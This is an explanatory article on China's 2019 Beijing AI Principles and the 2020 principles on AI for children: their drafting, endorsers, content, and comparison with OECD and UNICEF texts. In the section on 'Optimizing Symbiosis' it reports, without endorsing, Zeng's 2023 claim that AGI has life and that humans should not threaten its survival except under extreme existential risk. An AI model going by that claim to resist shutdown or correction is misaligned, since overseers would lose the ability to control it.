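# The Beijing AI Principles and the Beijing Principles on AI for Children

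## Who wrote the Beijing AI Principles, and who endorsed them?

The Beijing AI Principles are 15 short statements on how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, released them on 25 May 2019 and added 19 principles on AI and children in September 2020. Both documents are soft law, meaning published norms that no court or regulator enforces, and an organisation that endorses either one takes on no legal duty.

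China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued an AI development plan in 2017 that set 2025 as the target for new laws and ethical norms on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of national policies, distinguishes three Chinese statements of AI ethics that appeared in May and June 2019: BAAI's Beijing AI Principles, a pledge of self-discipline from an industry alliance, and eight Governance Principles from an expert group under the science ministry. The similarly named Beijing Consensus is a separate document about AI in education. Delegates from more than 100 countries adopted it a week before BAAI's release, at a conference that UNESCO and China's education ministry helped to organise, as Zhang reported in *Integration of AI with education advocated* (2019).

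### A researcher at one institute, a release by another

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute, was responsible for drafting the Beijing AI Principles. In *Yi Zeng*, an interview for the journal National Science Review, Jia (2020) identifies him as deputy director of CASIA's Research Center for Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence. By then he was regularly working on ethics, and in the summer of 2018 he had started a course on the philosophy and ethics of AI at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. He told Jia that more than 80% of the participants came from engineering schools.

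Zeng also directed BAAI's research centre on AI ethics, whose English name varies between sources (Ethics and Safety in some, Ethics and Sustainable Development in others). He therefore held positions at both institutions, which largely explains why different accounts credit the same document to CASIA, to BAAI or to Zeng himself. He has since moved. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) described him as a CASIA researcher in February 2026, but in July *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), from the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), introduced him as a chair professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence.

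The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was six months old when it released the principles. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District launched it in November 2018. BAAI describes itself as a non-profit institute whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. The news site Huanqiu names Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan among the participants. Despite its non-profit status, BAAI has ties to the state. Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* records backing from the science ministry and the Beijing city government, and a deputy science minister and a vice mayor of Beijing both spoke at the opening of BAAI's conference in October 2019.

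The city also has some claim to the document. Zeng told Jia that Beijing had released the principles "through" BAAI, and he presented them alongside the city's technical work in support of the national Governance Principles. His chronology is slightly off, since the national text came out on 17 June 2019, three weeks after the Beijing one. Still, his account suggests that he saw the release as part of a public programme and not just a statement by one laboratory.

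### The study that came first

Five months before the release, Zeng and two CASIA colleagues finished *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), a comparison of 27 proposals from around the world. A research centre of the science ministry supported the work. They grouped the proposals by publisher, with thirteen from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations, ten from industry and four from governments. The first group included the Asilomar AI Principles of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and the industry group included proposals from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind.

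Zeng and colleagues wanted to find out which concerns the proposals shared, even where their wording differed. They extracted the text of each principle, usually just its title, and added explanatory comments where the title made no sense alone. They then chose keywords by hand for ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) together with superintelligence. AGI means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI that exceeds those abilities.

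A hand-made list misses synonyms, so the researchers expanded it with word2vec, a technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, according to the words that tend to surround it. Words with similar uses end up with vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this, and the one in the study, is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the vectors of two words, and the value approaches 1 as their directions converge. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by this score, using vectors that Google had trained on news text. They cut each ranking at the first word whose meaning clearly differed from the keyword's, discarding that word and everything below it. They also added some phrases of similar meaning. For "fairness", they added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness"; for "collaboration", they added words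 such as "collaborative" and "collaborating". Judging by these examples, many of the words the method found were grammatical variants, which matter a good deal when the texts are a few lines long.

A proposal's topic coverage was then the number of topics it touched, divided by ten. A single appearance of one term was enough to count a topic, so the measure cannot distinguish a passing mention from a commitment. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, noting that "race" can refer to an arms race or to racial bias, and that "transparency" may be about fairness in one document and safety in another. They also cautioned that low coverage may reflect a choice of emphasis and does not prove that a proposal's writers neglected a subject.

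They compared the three groups of publishers and found that companies wrote more about collaboration and less about security and privacy. Governments wrote more about security, and significantly less than academia about accountability. They offered only tentative explanations, such as that companies may avoid privacy and security because these subjects are sensitive for them.

The comparison is weaker than its significance tests make it look. The government group has four documents, two of them from the same Japanese ministry and none from the Chinese government. The group for academia and non-profits includes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, which blurs the contrast with industry. The results are therefore not reliable evidence of how governments and companies in general write about AI. They are useful here as a record of what Zeng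 thought was missing shortly before he drafted his own list.

He and his colleagues ended with three recommendations.

- Academia and industry should give more weight to safety, which in their view many AI companies had not taken seriously. (The differences they describe between companies and governments actually concern security, which the study counts as a separate topic. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both.)
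- Writers of principles should plan for AGI and superintelligence. Most of the 27 proposals did not mention either, and the researchers argued that early planning would allow time to prepare for the risks.
- Principles should move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design. Existing proposals, they argued, asked only how AI could benefit people, and overlooked the prospect that human society itself would change. They wanted principles that considered both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

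The third is the most unusual, but it had a precedent in the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018, one of the 27 proposals and apparently the only Chinese one. Zeng and colleagues credit these principles to a "HAIP Initiative" without naming the people behind it, but the web page was on CASIA's domain, so they very probably came from Zeng's institute and perhaps from his group. The researchers found that the principles touched on eight of the ten topics, which tied them for seventh place, but ranked them only sixteenth by keywords because they went into little detail.

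All three recommendations have a counterpart in the 2019 text, which has a principle on controlling risks, another on long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence, and a reference to "Optimizing Symbiosis", Zeng's phrase for harmony between people and between people and AI. The Beijing text would also score ten out of ten on the study's measure of coverage, since each topic has at least one matching term in the 15 principles. This is good circumstantial evidence that the study influenced the drafting, though the coverage test is easy to pass because one matching word per topic is enough.

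Still, the study and the Beijing AI Principles are in some tension. The study mainly argued against adopting any single set of principles and for linking the existing ones into a common framework, yet five months later its first author produced another set. One can read the Beijing text as an attempt at such a framework, and its breadth supports that reading, but it does not say which earlier proposals it drew on.

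### The release and its endorsers

The fullest account of the release is on the web page *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which belongs to CASIA's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Zeng was that centre's director as late as November 2025, according to China Daily (2025), so the page is close to the events and also to the man it credits. It gives the date as 25 May 2019, names Zeng as lead drafter, and states that BAAI led the release. It names five bodies that endorsed the text on the same day:

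- Peking University
- Tsinghua University
- CASIA
- the Institute of Computing Technology, also part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA)

The list ends with "etc.", so there may have been others. No company appears on it by name.

These institutions are prominent in Chinese research, but they had ties to Zeng or BAAI. CASIA employed Zeng, the lead drafter. Peking and Tsinghua both participated in BAAI, and Zeng was also affiliated with a Berggruen Institute centre at Peking University. The endorsements show that institutions connected to Zeng and BAAI were willing to support the text publicly, but they are weak evidence of wider agreement.

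Most of the confusion concerns the alliance, AITISA. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the state news agency's report of 26 May, described an "AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". The league is evidently AITISA, and Xinhua says only that it took part and that the three firms were involved in it. TechNode (2019), which covers Chinese technology, reported that companies "such as Baidu, Alibaba, and Tencent" had themselves endorsed the principles, and Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* also listed the three firms as endorsers. Packt Hub, a trade site, wrongly reported that the universities and institutes helped develop the principles, when the CASIA centre credits them only with endorsement.

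The missing step matters because an alliance's signature does not bind its members or show that they were consulted. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, cite a Chinese research centre's count of 190 industry alliances in the country's AI sector by 2019. They write that a government sponsor typically sets up the alliance, helps finance it and supervises its decisions. Their case study is another body with a confusingly similar name, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which produced the self-discipline pledge of May 2019. Of the AIIA's 567 listed members, 511 were companies, but state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the top-tier seats. When the AIIA published its draft pledge, New America's *Translation* noted that it was unclear whether all the members would sign on to it.

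AITISA may work differently, and we can't tell from one alliance's figures how another reached its decision, but the same doubt applies. Baidu has a second indirect connection because it took part in BAAI, and it may well have approved of the text, but that is not a public endorsement in its own name. Alibaba and Tencent's only documented link to the release is through AITISA.

The Beijing AI Principles were unveiled on Saturday, 25 May 2019, according to the CASIA centre and a Xinhua report dated 26 May. TechNode gives the date as 28 May, and other writers have repeated it, but this cannot be right because Xinhua had already reported the unveiling. The later date may come from the republication of the news. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) is dated 28 May and carries nearly the same text as Xinhua's report, but still gives the 25th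 as the day of the unveiling.

Xinhua mistakenly called Zeng "BAAI director". Huanqiu's report on the 2019 launch of BAAI's programme for scholars identifies Huang Tiejun as the academy's president, and Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) names Zhang Hongjiang as chairman of its council. Zeng directed the ethics centre inside BAAI, and Xinhua probably shortened his title.

### Who else took part in the drafting

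It is harder to say how much of the text is Zeng's. The CASIA centre calls him the lead drafter and says he "led the development of the principles". Jia writes that he "jointly led the drafting" of both the Beijing principles and the national Governance Principles. The two accounts are compatible, since a lead drafter may share the leadership, and Jia's "jointly" describes both documents at once and may fit the national one better. The centre's account is more specific, but Zeng himself ran the centre. It is safest to say that Zeng led the drafting, possibly with others.

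The other drafters are unknown. The CASIA centre, Xinhua and Jia do not mention a second drafter, a working group or a consultation, and no Chinese-language account has been found that identifies them. Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, Zeng's co-authors on the 2018 study, are the obvious candidates, but no source links either of them to the drafting. There is also no sign of a published draft or a call for comments, so it is impossible to tell whether the endorsers shaped the text or first saw it when it was ready to sign.

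## What do the Beijing AI Principles ask for?

Seven of the 15 principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. This table condenses the English text on the CASIA centre's page, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*.

| Group | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good | Design AI to advance society and benefit all mankind and the environment |
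| | For Humanity | Serve human values; respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights; do not turn AI against people |
| | Be Responsible | Researchers and developers should weigh the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and act to reduce them |
| | Control Risks | Keep improving the reliability and controllability of systems and the security of data |
| | Be Ethical | Make systems as fair as possible, and more transparent, explainable, traceable and accountable |
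| | Be Diverse and Inclusive | Benefit as many people as possible, especially those whom AI applications tend to neglect |
| | Open and Share | Set up open platforms, avoid monopolies over data and platforms, and spread opportunities across regions and industries |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly | Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended and to avoid misuse |
| | Informed-consent | Obtain informed consent from stakeholders and let users withdraw data or leave a service |
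| | Education and Training | Help stakeholders adapt to AI psychologically, emotionally and technically |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment | Take care with applications that could greatly affect jobs |
| | Harmony and Cooperation | Cooperate across fields, organisations and regions |
| | Adaptation and Moderation | Revise principles, policies and regulations as AI develops, without hindering its proper use |
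| | Subdivision and Implementation | Write detailed guidelines for particular fields and put them into practice |
| | Long-term Planning | Study the risks of more advanced AI and plan for them |

Only two of the 15 principles specify who should act. Be Responsible is addressed to researchers and developers, and Use Wisely and Properly is addressed to users. For the rest, readers have to infer who should act from the group each principle belongs to: developers for research, operators of AI systems for use, and presumably officials, companies and standards bodies for governance. None of the governance principles mentions a government. The principles usually use "should", but Xinhua's English summary used "shall", which made them sound more like a statute.

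### Consent and employment

The informed-consent provision asks for all stakeholders' consent to an AI system's effect on their "rights and interests", which cover far more than the processing of their data. Its terms for withdrawal are narrower. It calls for "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms", but only "when unexpected circumstances occur" and only to protect users. That leaves out people who simply change their minds, as well as someone whose face a shop camera records, who is a stakeholder but hardly a user.

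Zeng read the clause more generously. Four months after the release, *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cited it alongside the European Union's data protection regulation in support of erasing data when people change their minds. They considered it easy to delete data from a database, and thought the "real technological bottleneck" was removing the data from the model and retraining it at minimum cost. A recognition model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to fit the faces in its training data, so deleting a photograph leaves those adjustments in place.

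The Optimizing Employment principle calls for an "inclusive attitude" to AI's effects on jobs and a "cautious attitude" to promoting applications that may have "huge impacts" on them. The drafters did not define "huge" or say whether caution means a delay, a trial or a consultation with workers. In his 2020 interview with Jia, Zeng argued that workers should receive "reasonable rewards" because they produce the data that AI systems learn from and may then lose their jobs to those systems. He also suggested community service and elderly care as sources of new work.

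The clause also omits pay, hours and safety. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from late 2020, Zeng described a planning algorithm that required food-delivery riders to deliver ever faster because other riders had done so, with fines for those who fell behind. These riders still had jobs, and the principle offers them little beyond a general call for caution.

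### Superintelligence and the "malicious AI race"

The Long-term Planning principle encourages continuous research on the risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and proposes "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. It closely follows the 2018 study, in which Zeng and colleagues called for "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence.

The text does not define these terms. Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) later defined them in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, where augmented intelligence extends people through technology such as brain-computer interfaces. The paper's biographical notes list Enmeng Lu as a main contributor to drafting the Beijing AI Principles, so Zeng had at least one co-drafter.

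The principle requires little. A laboratory could comply by funding some research, without testing its systems for dangerous abilities or stopping at any level of capability. Even this was unusual in 2019, though one of the 27 proposals in the 2018 study covered all ten topics, including AGI and superintelligence. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, therefore went too far in writing, in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, that the text's long-term outlook was unique among global principles.

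Harmony and Cooperation adopts another of the study's recommendations, the move from human-centred to harmonious design. It calls for a global "AI governance ecosystem" in which participants share experience and avoid a "malicious AI race". The word "malicious" leaves room for ordinary competition, but the text does not specify when a race becomes malicious or what a leading company or country should give up to prevent one. The principle also cites the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" without explaining it.

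### Optimizing Symbiosis

In his 2020 slides, Zeng traces the phrase to the Confucian idea of harmony, from about 500 BCE. He extends it from harmony among self, family and governments to harmony among races and countries, and finally between humans and AI. According to Gal, Zeng explained it as the principle that all forms of life evolve in harmony rather than in competition.

He presents harmony as an idea also found outside China. In the slides, he sets it beside *wa*, the Japanese ideal of unity within a group, and ubuntu, an African philosophy he summarises as "I am because we are". Harmony also leaves room for difference, and he offered Jia the maxim "Be in Harmony, yet be different" for coordinating AI governance among cultures.

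Extending harmony to AI is the contentious part because it suggests that an AI system could have interests of its own. The Beijing text does not include the 2018 study's references to "cognitive living systems", and it still says that AI research should serve humanity. The 2023 principles go much further. They state that AGI and superintelligence "have life", that humans should respect their privacy, and that humans should not threaten their survival for humanity's own benefit except in the face of an extreme existential risk. These claims are not in the 2019 text, so endorsing it did not mean agreeing to them.

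Zeng wants human control alongside harmony. In a later set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng describes a move from preventing risk to optimizing symbiosis, but also insists on "meaningful and sufficient human control". The 2019 phrase gives a direction but no way to settle a conflict between people, or between people and AI.

### One Chinese phrase, two English versions

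According to the preamble on the CASIA centre's page, AI should support the construction of "a community of common destiny". The English version printed in a German data-protection journal in October 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), has "a human community with a shared future" instead. Both are established translations of the same Chinese term, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*, and Beijing Review lists the second among several in use. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp, who worked from the Chinese, also found no significant difference from the official English apart from some mistranslations.

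The phrase is a fixed term of Chinese foreign policy. Chen, in the China Media Project dictionary entry *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, dates its official use by the Communist Party to Hu Jintao's report to the party congress in November 2012. Xi Jinping made it central to his diplomacy, and it entered the constitution in 2018. By late 2015 official translators had replaced "destiny" with "future", apparently because "destiny" suggested inevitability and expansion to some foreign audiences.

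Chen argues that the phrase expresses a state-centred view of human rights, in which national interest comes before the rights of individuals. On that reading, the preamble is hard to reconcile with For Humanity, which supports privacy, freedom and autonomy without giving the state precedence. But the phrase is so common in official writing that it is weak evidence of what the drafters believed. It also appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2023 proposal on AI governance, *全球人工智能治理倡议*.

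### The OECD principles of the same week

The closest foreign counterpart is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, three days before the Beijing release. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments.

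The two texts overlap a great deal. Both support AI that benefits people and the environment, includes underrepresented groups, and respects privacy, dignity and autonomy. They also call for systems that are fair, explainable, robust, secure and accountable, and support training for workers and international cooperation.

Only the OECD text mentions the rule of law, democratic values and internationally recognised labour rights. It also says that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should be able to challenge the outcome if the system harms them. The Beijing text lets people consent and perhaps withdraw, but does not provide for contesting a decision. The OECD also gives governments tasks of their own, such as reviewing their regulations and supporting displaced workers.

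Only the Beijing text addresses AGI, superintelligence and an AI race. It is also the only one to mention informed consent, data revocation, monopolies over data and platforms, and caution about promoting applications that threaten jobs.

Neither the Beijing AI Principles nor the OECD recommendation is legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to its recommendation to do their utmost to implement it. China was not among those governments, although the leaders of the G20, to which China belongs, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019. The OECD also instructed a committee to report on implementation within five years. That review led the OECD to revise the recommendation in May 2024, adding provisions on misinformation and on overriding or shutting down systems that behave in undesired ways. The Beijing principle called "Adaptation and Moderation" also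 calls for revisions, but does not say when they should happen or who should make them.

### A worked example: cameras in a lecture hall

In 2019, China Pharmaceutical University reportedly introduced face recognition in its lecture halls to record attendance and judge whether students were paying attention, as Zeng and colleagues recount in their article on the technology.

The principles settle a few points. The university should not install the cameras secretly, because Informed-consent requires students to understand how the system affects them. It should not leave the records in an unprotected database, as the Shenzhen company SenseNets did with more than 2.5 million, because Control Risks covers data security. Its staff should also know enough about the system to avoid misusing it. Other questions remain open:

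- **Refusal.** Students who must attend cannot easily say no. The text does not require an alternative, such as a paper register, or say whether enrolling counts as consent.
- **Accuracy.** Systems should be reliable, but the text sets no maximum error rate. A system that the South Wales Police used produced 2,297 false matches out of 2,470, which would surely fail any test. It is much less clear whether one error in a hundred would pass.
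- **Fairness.** In one evaluation of software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, error rates in classifying gender were up to 34.4 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Developers should make systems "as fair as possible", but the drafters did not say how large a remaining gap is tolerable.
- **Deletion.** Graduation is not an unexpected circumstance, so a former student may have no claim to deletion. The text also does not say whether revocation extends to a model that has already learned from the student's face.
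- **Redress.** The text names no auditor to inspect the system, no body to hear a complaint and no penalty.

Zeng and colleagues thought the university should not monitor attention at all. They argued that software cannot reliably read complex emotions from points on a face, that students would start acting for the cameras, and that teachers would come to rely on statistics instead of getting to know their students. They applied a rule from the *Analects* of Confucius, that you should not do to others what you would not want them to do to you. Zeng had led the drafting of the Beijing text only months earlier, and Gal called that text "action-oriented", but Zeng and colleagues did not derive their verdict from it.

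Binding rules have since settled some of these questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which the Ministry of Public Security approved, took effect on 1 June 2025. Operators must tell people the purpose, method and retention period, and must file with the authorities within 30 working days of reaching 100,000 stored facial records, according to Global Times' *China issues measures for safe application of facial recognition technology*. They may not coerce people into verifying their identity by face. They must also carry out impact assessments, and the cyberspace and public security authorities enforce the measures, according to a summary in AGORA's *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). But the measures exempt research and algorithm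 training, so they do not address how to remove a person's data from a trained model, a problem Zeng and colleagues identified in 2019.

### Can principles work without enforcement?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI and that many of these resembled the principles of medical ethics. He argued that medicine can use such principles because of the institutions around them. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have long-established professional norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and licensing boards and malpractice law to hold them to account. AI development has nothing comparable in any of these four respects.

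Agreement on principles can also be shallower than it looks, because words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several defensible meanings. People who endorse the same sentence may not discover that they disagree until they have to apply it. In the lecture hall example, the university and its students could both appeal to For Humanity.

Mittelstadt supports his case with research on professional codes. One study found that the ethics code of the ACM, a computing association, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. This evidence concerns professional and corporate codes. A public statement by prestigious institutions might work differently,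 for instance through reputational pressure, but Mittelstadt argues that such pressure lasts only as long as public attention does.

The Beijing drafters anticipated part of the objection. The principle of Subdivision and Implementation calls for "more specific and detailed guidelines" for particular fields, to be applied throughout the life cycle of AI, which is close to Mittelstadt's own call for guidance by sector and case. Zeng went further when Jia asked whether AI research should undergo ethical review as biomedical research does. He favoured, "in theory", ethics committees for education, academia and industry, and thought they would be more useful if their members worked with technical teams. He also proposed public platforms for evaluation and training, such as AI Governance Online, and wanted a mechanism for checking the safety and security of AI services before deployment.

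These proposals address method more than accountability. A committee could tell the university what error rate is acceptable and whether students need an alternative. But Zeng did not say that a committee could block a product, or what would happen to a company that ignored its advice. A company could also decline to use a voluntary platform. The proposals also don't require anyone to put the people a system affects ahead of commercial interests.

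Zeng seems to agree with Mittelstadt that principles are not enough. His 2020 slides list them as one component of governance alongside others, such as technical standards and law, and he told Jia that the government's "top-down design and execution are essential". The objection still holds against the Beijing AI Principles on their own, and Zeng's reply works only if someone else makes enforceable rules, as Chinese regulators did for face recognition six years later.

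## What do the principles on AI for children add, and who endorsed them?

The Beijing AI Principles call for detailed guidelines in particular fields. On 14 September 2020, sixteen months after the general principles, BAAI released one such guideline, *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, which lists 19 principles and has 15 endorsers. Some accounts in English call these Children's Principles the "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence for Children", which is easy to confuse with the May 2019 Beijing Consensus on AI in education.

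Foreign Policy News' *Artificial Intelligence for children*, by Ammar Younas, a scholar based at CASIA, reports why Zeng wanted a separate document. Zeng argued that general principles left plenty of room for work on particular technologies and groups of people. Children needed that work because online courses, games and other software were exposing them to more AI, and they had limited ability to recognise its benefits and risks. He also thought many products needed better privacy, security and data protection, and that child users received too little care. He hoped to help companies avoid risks as well as protect minors.

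Zeng added that nobody in the world had yet developed ethical principles on AI for children. UNICEF released a draft of its *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) two days later, on 16 September. The draft followed consultations on several continents and built on an earlier memorandum on AI and child rights by UNICEF and the University of California, Berkeley. But Zeng was right that the subject had been neglected. UNICEF had reviewed 19 national AI strategies and found few specific mentions of children's rights beyond education, health and privacy.

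In *Beijing Consensus of Artificial Intelligence for Children*, Younas and Babadjanova repeat Zeng's reasons but present the principles as an effort to prevent juvenile delinquency. The principles offer little support for that reading, because the only crimes they mention are crimes against children.

### What comes from the UN Convention

The principles for children fall into four groups: four values, five rights, six responsibilities and four governance principles. A note cites the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as a partial source for the values and rights. For the definition of a child, it refers readers to the Convention, which covers everyone under 18, and to local law.

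Fairness, one of the four values, draws most clearly on the Convention. It rules out distinctions based on race, language, religion, disability and other characteristics of the child or the child's parents, and its list closely follows Article 2. The English version has "nationality, or social origin" where the treaty has "national, ethnic or social origin", which may be only a matter of translation. Children First gives priority to children's needs, rights and interests, which is a little stronger than the treaty's rule that a child's best interests should be "a primary consideration". Dignity protects children's thoughts, wishes, emotions and self-esteem. Growth calls for AI that responds to curiosity, supports different personalities and guides children towards "sound and scientific values", without indicating who decides which values are sound.

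The right to Safety Protection repeats the treaty's list of abuses almost word for word, from violence and neglect to sexual exploitation, and adds that AI should help combat child trafficking and other crimes. Under Physical and Mental Health, AI could also help doctors diagnose childhood diseases, and under Quality Education it should make teaching fairer and more inclusive. Under Expression of Will, which adapts the child's right to be heard, AI developers should listen to children's opinions and let them speak freely when they interact with AI.

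Privacy Protection has the most practical content of the five. Collecting a child's data requires a guardian's informed consent and must be "legal, proper and necessary". Children and their caregivers should be able to refuse, erase data and revoke authorisations. Unlike the 2019 text, the Children's Principles do not limit this to unexpected circumstances, but they do not mention trained models either.

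### What is specific to AI

Most of what the principles on AI for children add is in the six responsibilities. "Ensure Informed" requires clear notice to children and caregivers when they are dealing with a machine or with unreal content made by AI. This fills a gap in the Beijing AI Principles. "Explain Accordingly" calls for explanations that suit a child's stage of development and ways for children to give feedback. It sets no age bands, so a developer would have to work out what a six-year-old and a fifteen-year-old each need.

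Under "Control Risks", the Beijing Principles on AI for Children call for children's products to meet higher standards of maturity, reliability, controllability and security than other products. This is because researchers have yet to establish how AI affects children's minds, bodies and behaviour, and because children behave unpredictably. A company that doesn't know whether its product harms children should therefore be cautious, rather than treat the lack of evidence as permission to go ahead. The principles do not specify how much higher the standards should be or who should set them.

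Be Sustainable applies the same caution to the long term, warning against short-term benefits that bring later harm. Train and Guide calls for education that steers children and adults away from "blind faith, obsession, or misinterpretation". Be Responsible calls for including families in discussions of design and use, and for a quick and effective way to correct errors.

The governance principles recommend long-term follow-up studies and periodic assessments, cooperation among families, companies and governments, and a global platform for sharing experience. The principle on the legal system is much blunter than anything in the 2019 text, calling for review and accountability bodies that would "severely punish" people and groups who use AI to infringe children's rights. The endorsers cannot punish anyone, so this is advice to legislators. The principles for children do not mention AGI, superintelligence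 or the "malicious AI race".

### Fifteen endorsers

Seven companies endorsed the Children's Principles in their own names, whereas the 2019 list named none.

| Kind of endorser | Beijing AI Principles (2019) | Children's Principles (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Peking University; Tsinghua University; CASIA; Institute of Computing Technology | BAAI; CASIA; Institute of Computing Technology; Institute of Psychology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Tsinghua's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and its Institute of AI International Governance; Peking University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence |
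| Industry alliance | AITISA | AITISA |
| Technology firms | None named | Xiaomi; Megvii; 360 Total Security |
| Education and training companies | None named | Tomorrow Advancing Life (TAL); Gaosi Education; Tongxing Academy; Geekbang |

The company signatures are an advance on 2019. Some come from firms that teach children, which have something to lose if parents or regulators hold them to the text. The Institute of Psychology adds relevant expertise that the 2019 list lacked. However, the two universities signed through individual institutes this time, and BAAI is endorsing its own document.

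Xiaomi and Megvii had already taken part in BAAI. Four of the seven companies had also joined a national programme of AI platforms in August 2019, according to EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI*. Megvii joined for image sensing, Qihoo 360 for cybersecurity, TAL for smart education and Xiaomi for smart homes. No children's charity, school or parents' association is on the list, a notable omission given that the text calls for including families in the discussion.

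The endorsement page invites more organisations to sign and help with implementation, but endorsers do not have to report on what they do. At least one endorser, Xiaomi, was also among the 40 companies, research institutes and law firms behind a later consensus on AI and minors, according to MLex's *Chinese AI firms, tech giants back ethical norms to protect minors* (2025). Alibaba, which was not an endorser in 2020, joined the new consensus too.

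### UNICEF's draft, two days later

UNICEF addressed its draft to governments and businesses and organised it around nine requirements. One requirement is to teach governments and businesses about children's rights. The others cover children's development, inclusion, fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability, preparing children for a world with AI, and creating the conditions for meeting these aims. The Beijing text has a counterpart to most of the nine, but its training is for children and caregivers, not for the officials and engineers who make the decisions.

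The two documents differ more in scope. UNICEF's requirements all apply if children interact with a system, if its makers designed it for children, or if it affects them. They would therefore cover software that helps a welfare office decide a family's benefits, even if no child uses it. The Beijing principles on values and responsibilities are written for "AI for children", and only those on rights refer to AI development in general. The welfare software would have to respect a child's privacy, but it is unclear whether it must meet the higher standards of the "Control Risks" principle.

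Both texts call for children to have a voice, and UNICEF consulted some children before writing its text. Almost 250 children took part in nine workshops in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States, and more than 200 experts from 39 countries attended separate meetings. Neither the Beijing text nor Younas's account of its release mentions any consultation with children.

The Beijing principles and UNICEF differ partly in outlook. The Beijing preamble describes children as "disadvantaged and vulnerable" and in need of society's special attention. UNICEF rejects treating them as passive objects of care and starts from their agency and rights. The Beijing drafters accepted some of this in the Expression of Will principle, but they put the duty to listen on developers and gave children no say over whether a product goes ahead.

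**Guardians.** Six of the 19 Beijing principles give parents or other caregivers a role, such as consenting to data collection or helping a child use AI. The drafters did not explain what happens when a child and a parent disagree. For example, the privacy principle gives both the right to consent and to refuse, but it doesn't settle whose choice applies if a fourteen-year-old wants to delete an account that a parent wants to keep.

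This is a common weakness. In *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reviewed guidelines on AI ethics and found little about how guardians should decide on a child's behalf, and no help with joint decisions. They criticised UNICEF, among others, for assuming that parents know more about technology than their children. The Beijing text partly avoids that assumption, because its Train and Guide principle treats parents as also needing to learn about AI.

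UNICEF's draft came with a roadmap for policymakers and a planning sheet for software teams. UNICEF then recruited eight organisations, including the clothing retailer H&M, to try out the guidance and document the results, according to its *Growing up in an AI world* (2021). The organisations were in Finland, Japan, Nigeria, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Scottish government adopted the guidance as part of its AI strategy.

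Zeng had similar plans. Foreign Policy News reported that a working group on AI and children would collect cases of good and bad use, encourage Chinese and foreign companies to protect children's rights, provide material for policymakers and share its experience abroad. Abhishek Gupta, summarising press coverage of both documents in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, expected pilot programmes to follow from each. But the Beijing text has no checklist, assessment method or timetable, so an engineer at Xiaomi or TAL would have had much less to work with.

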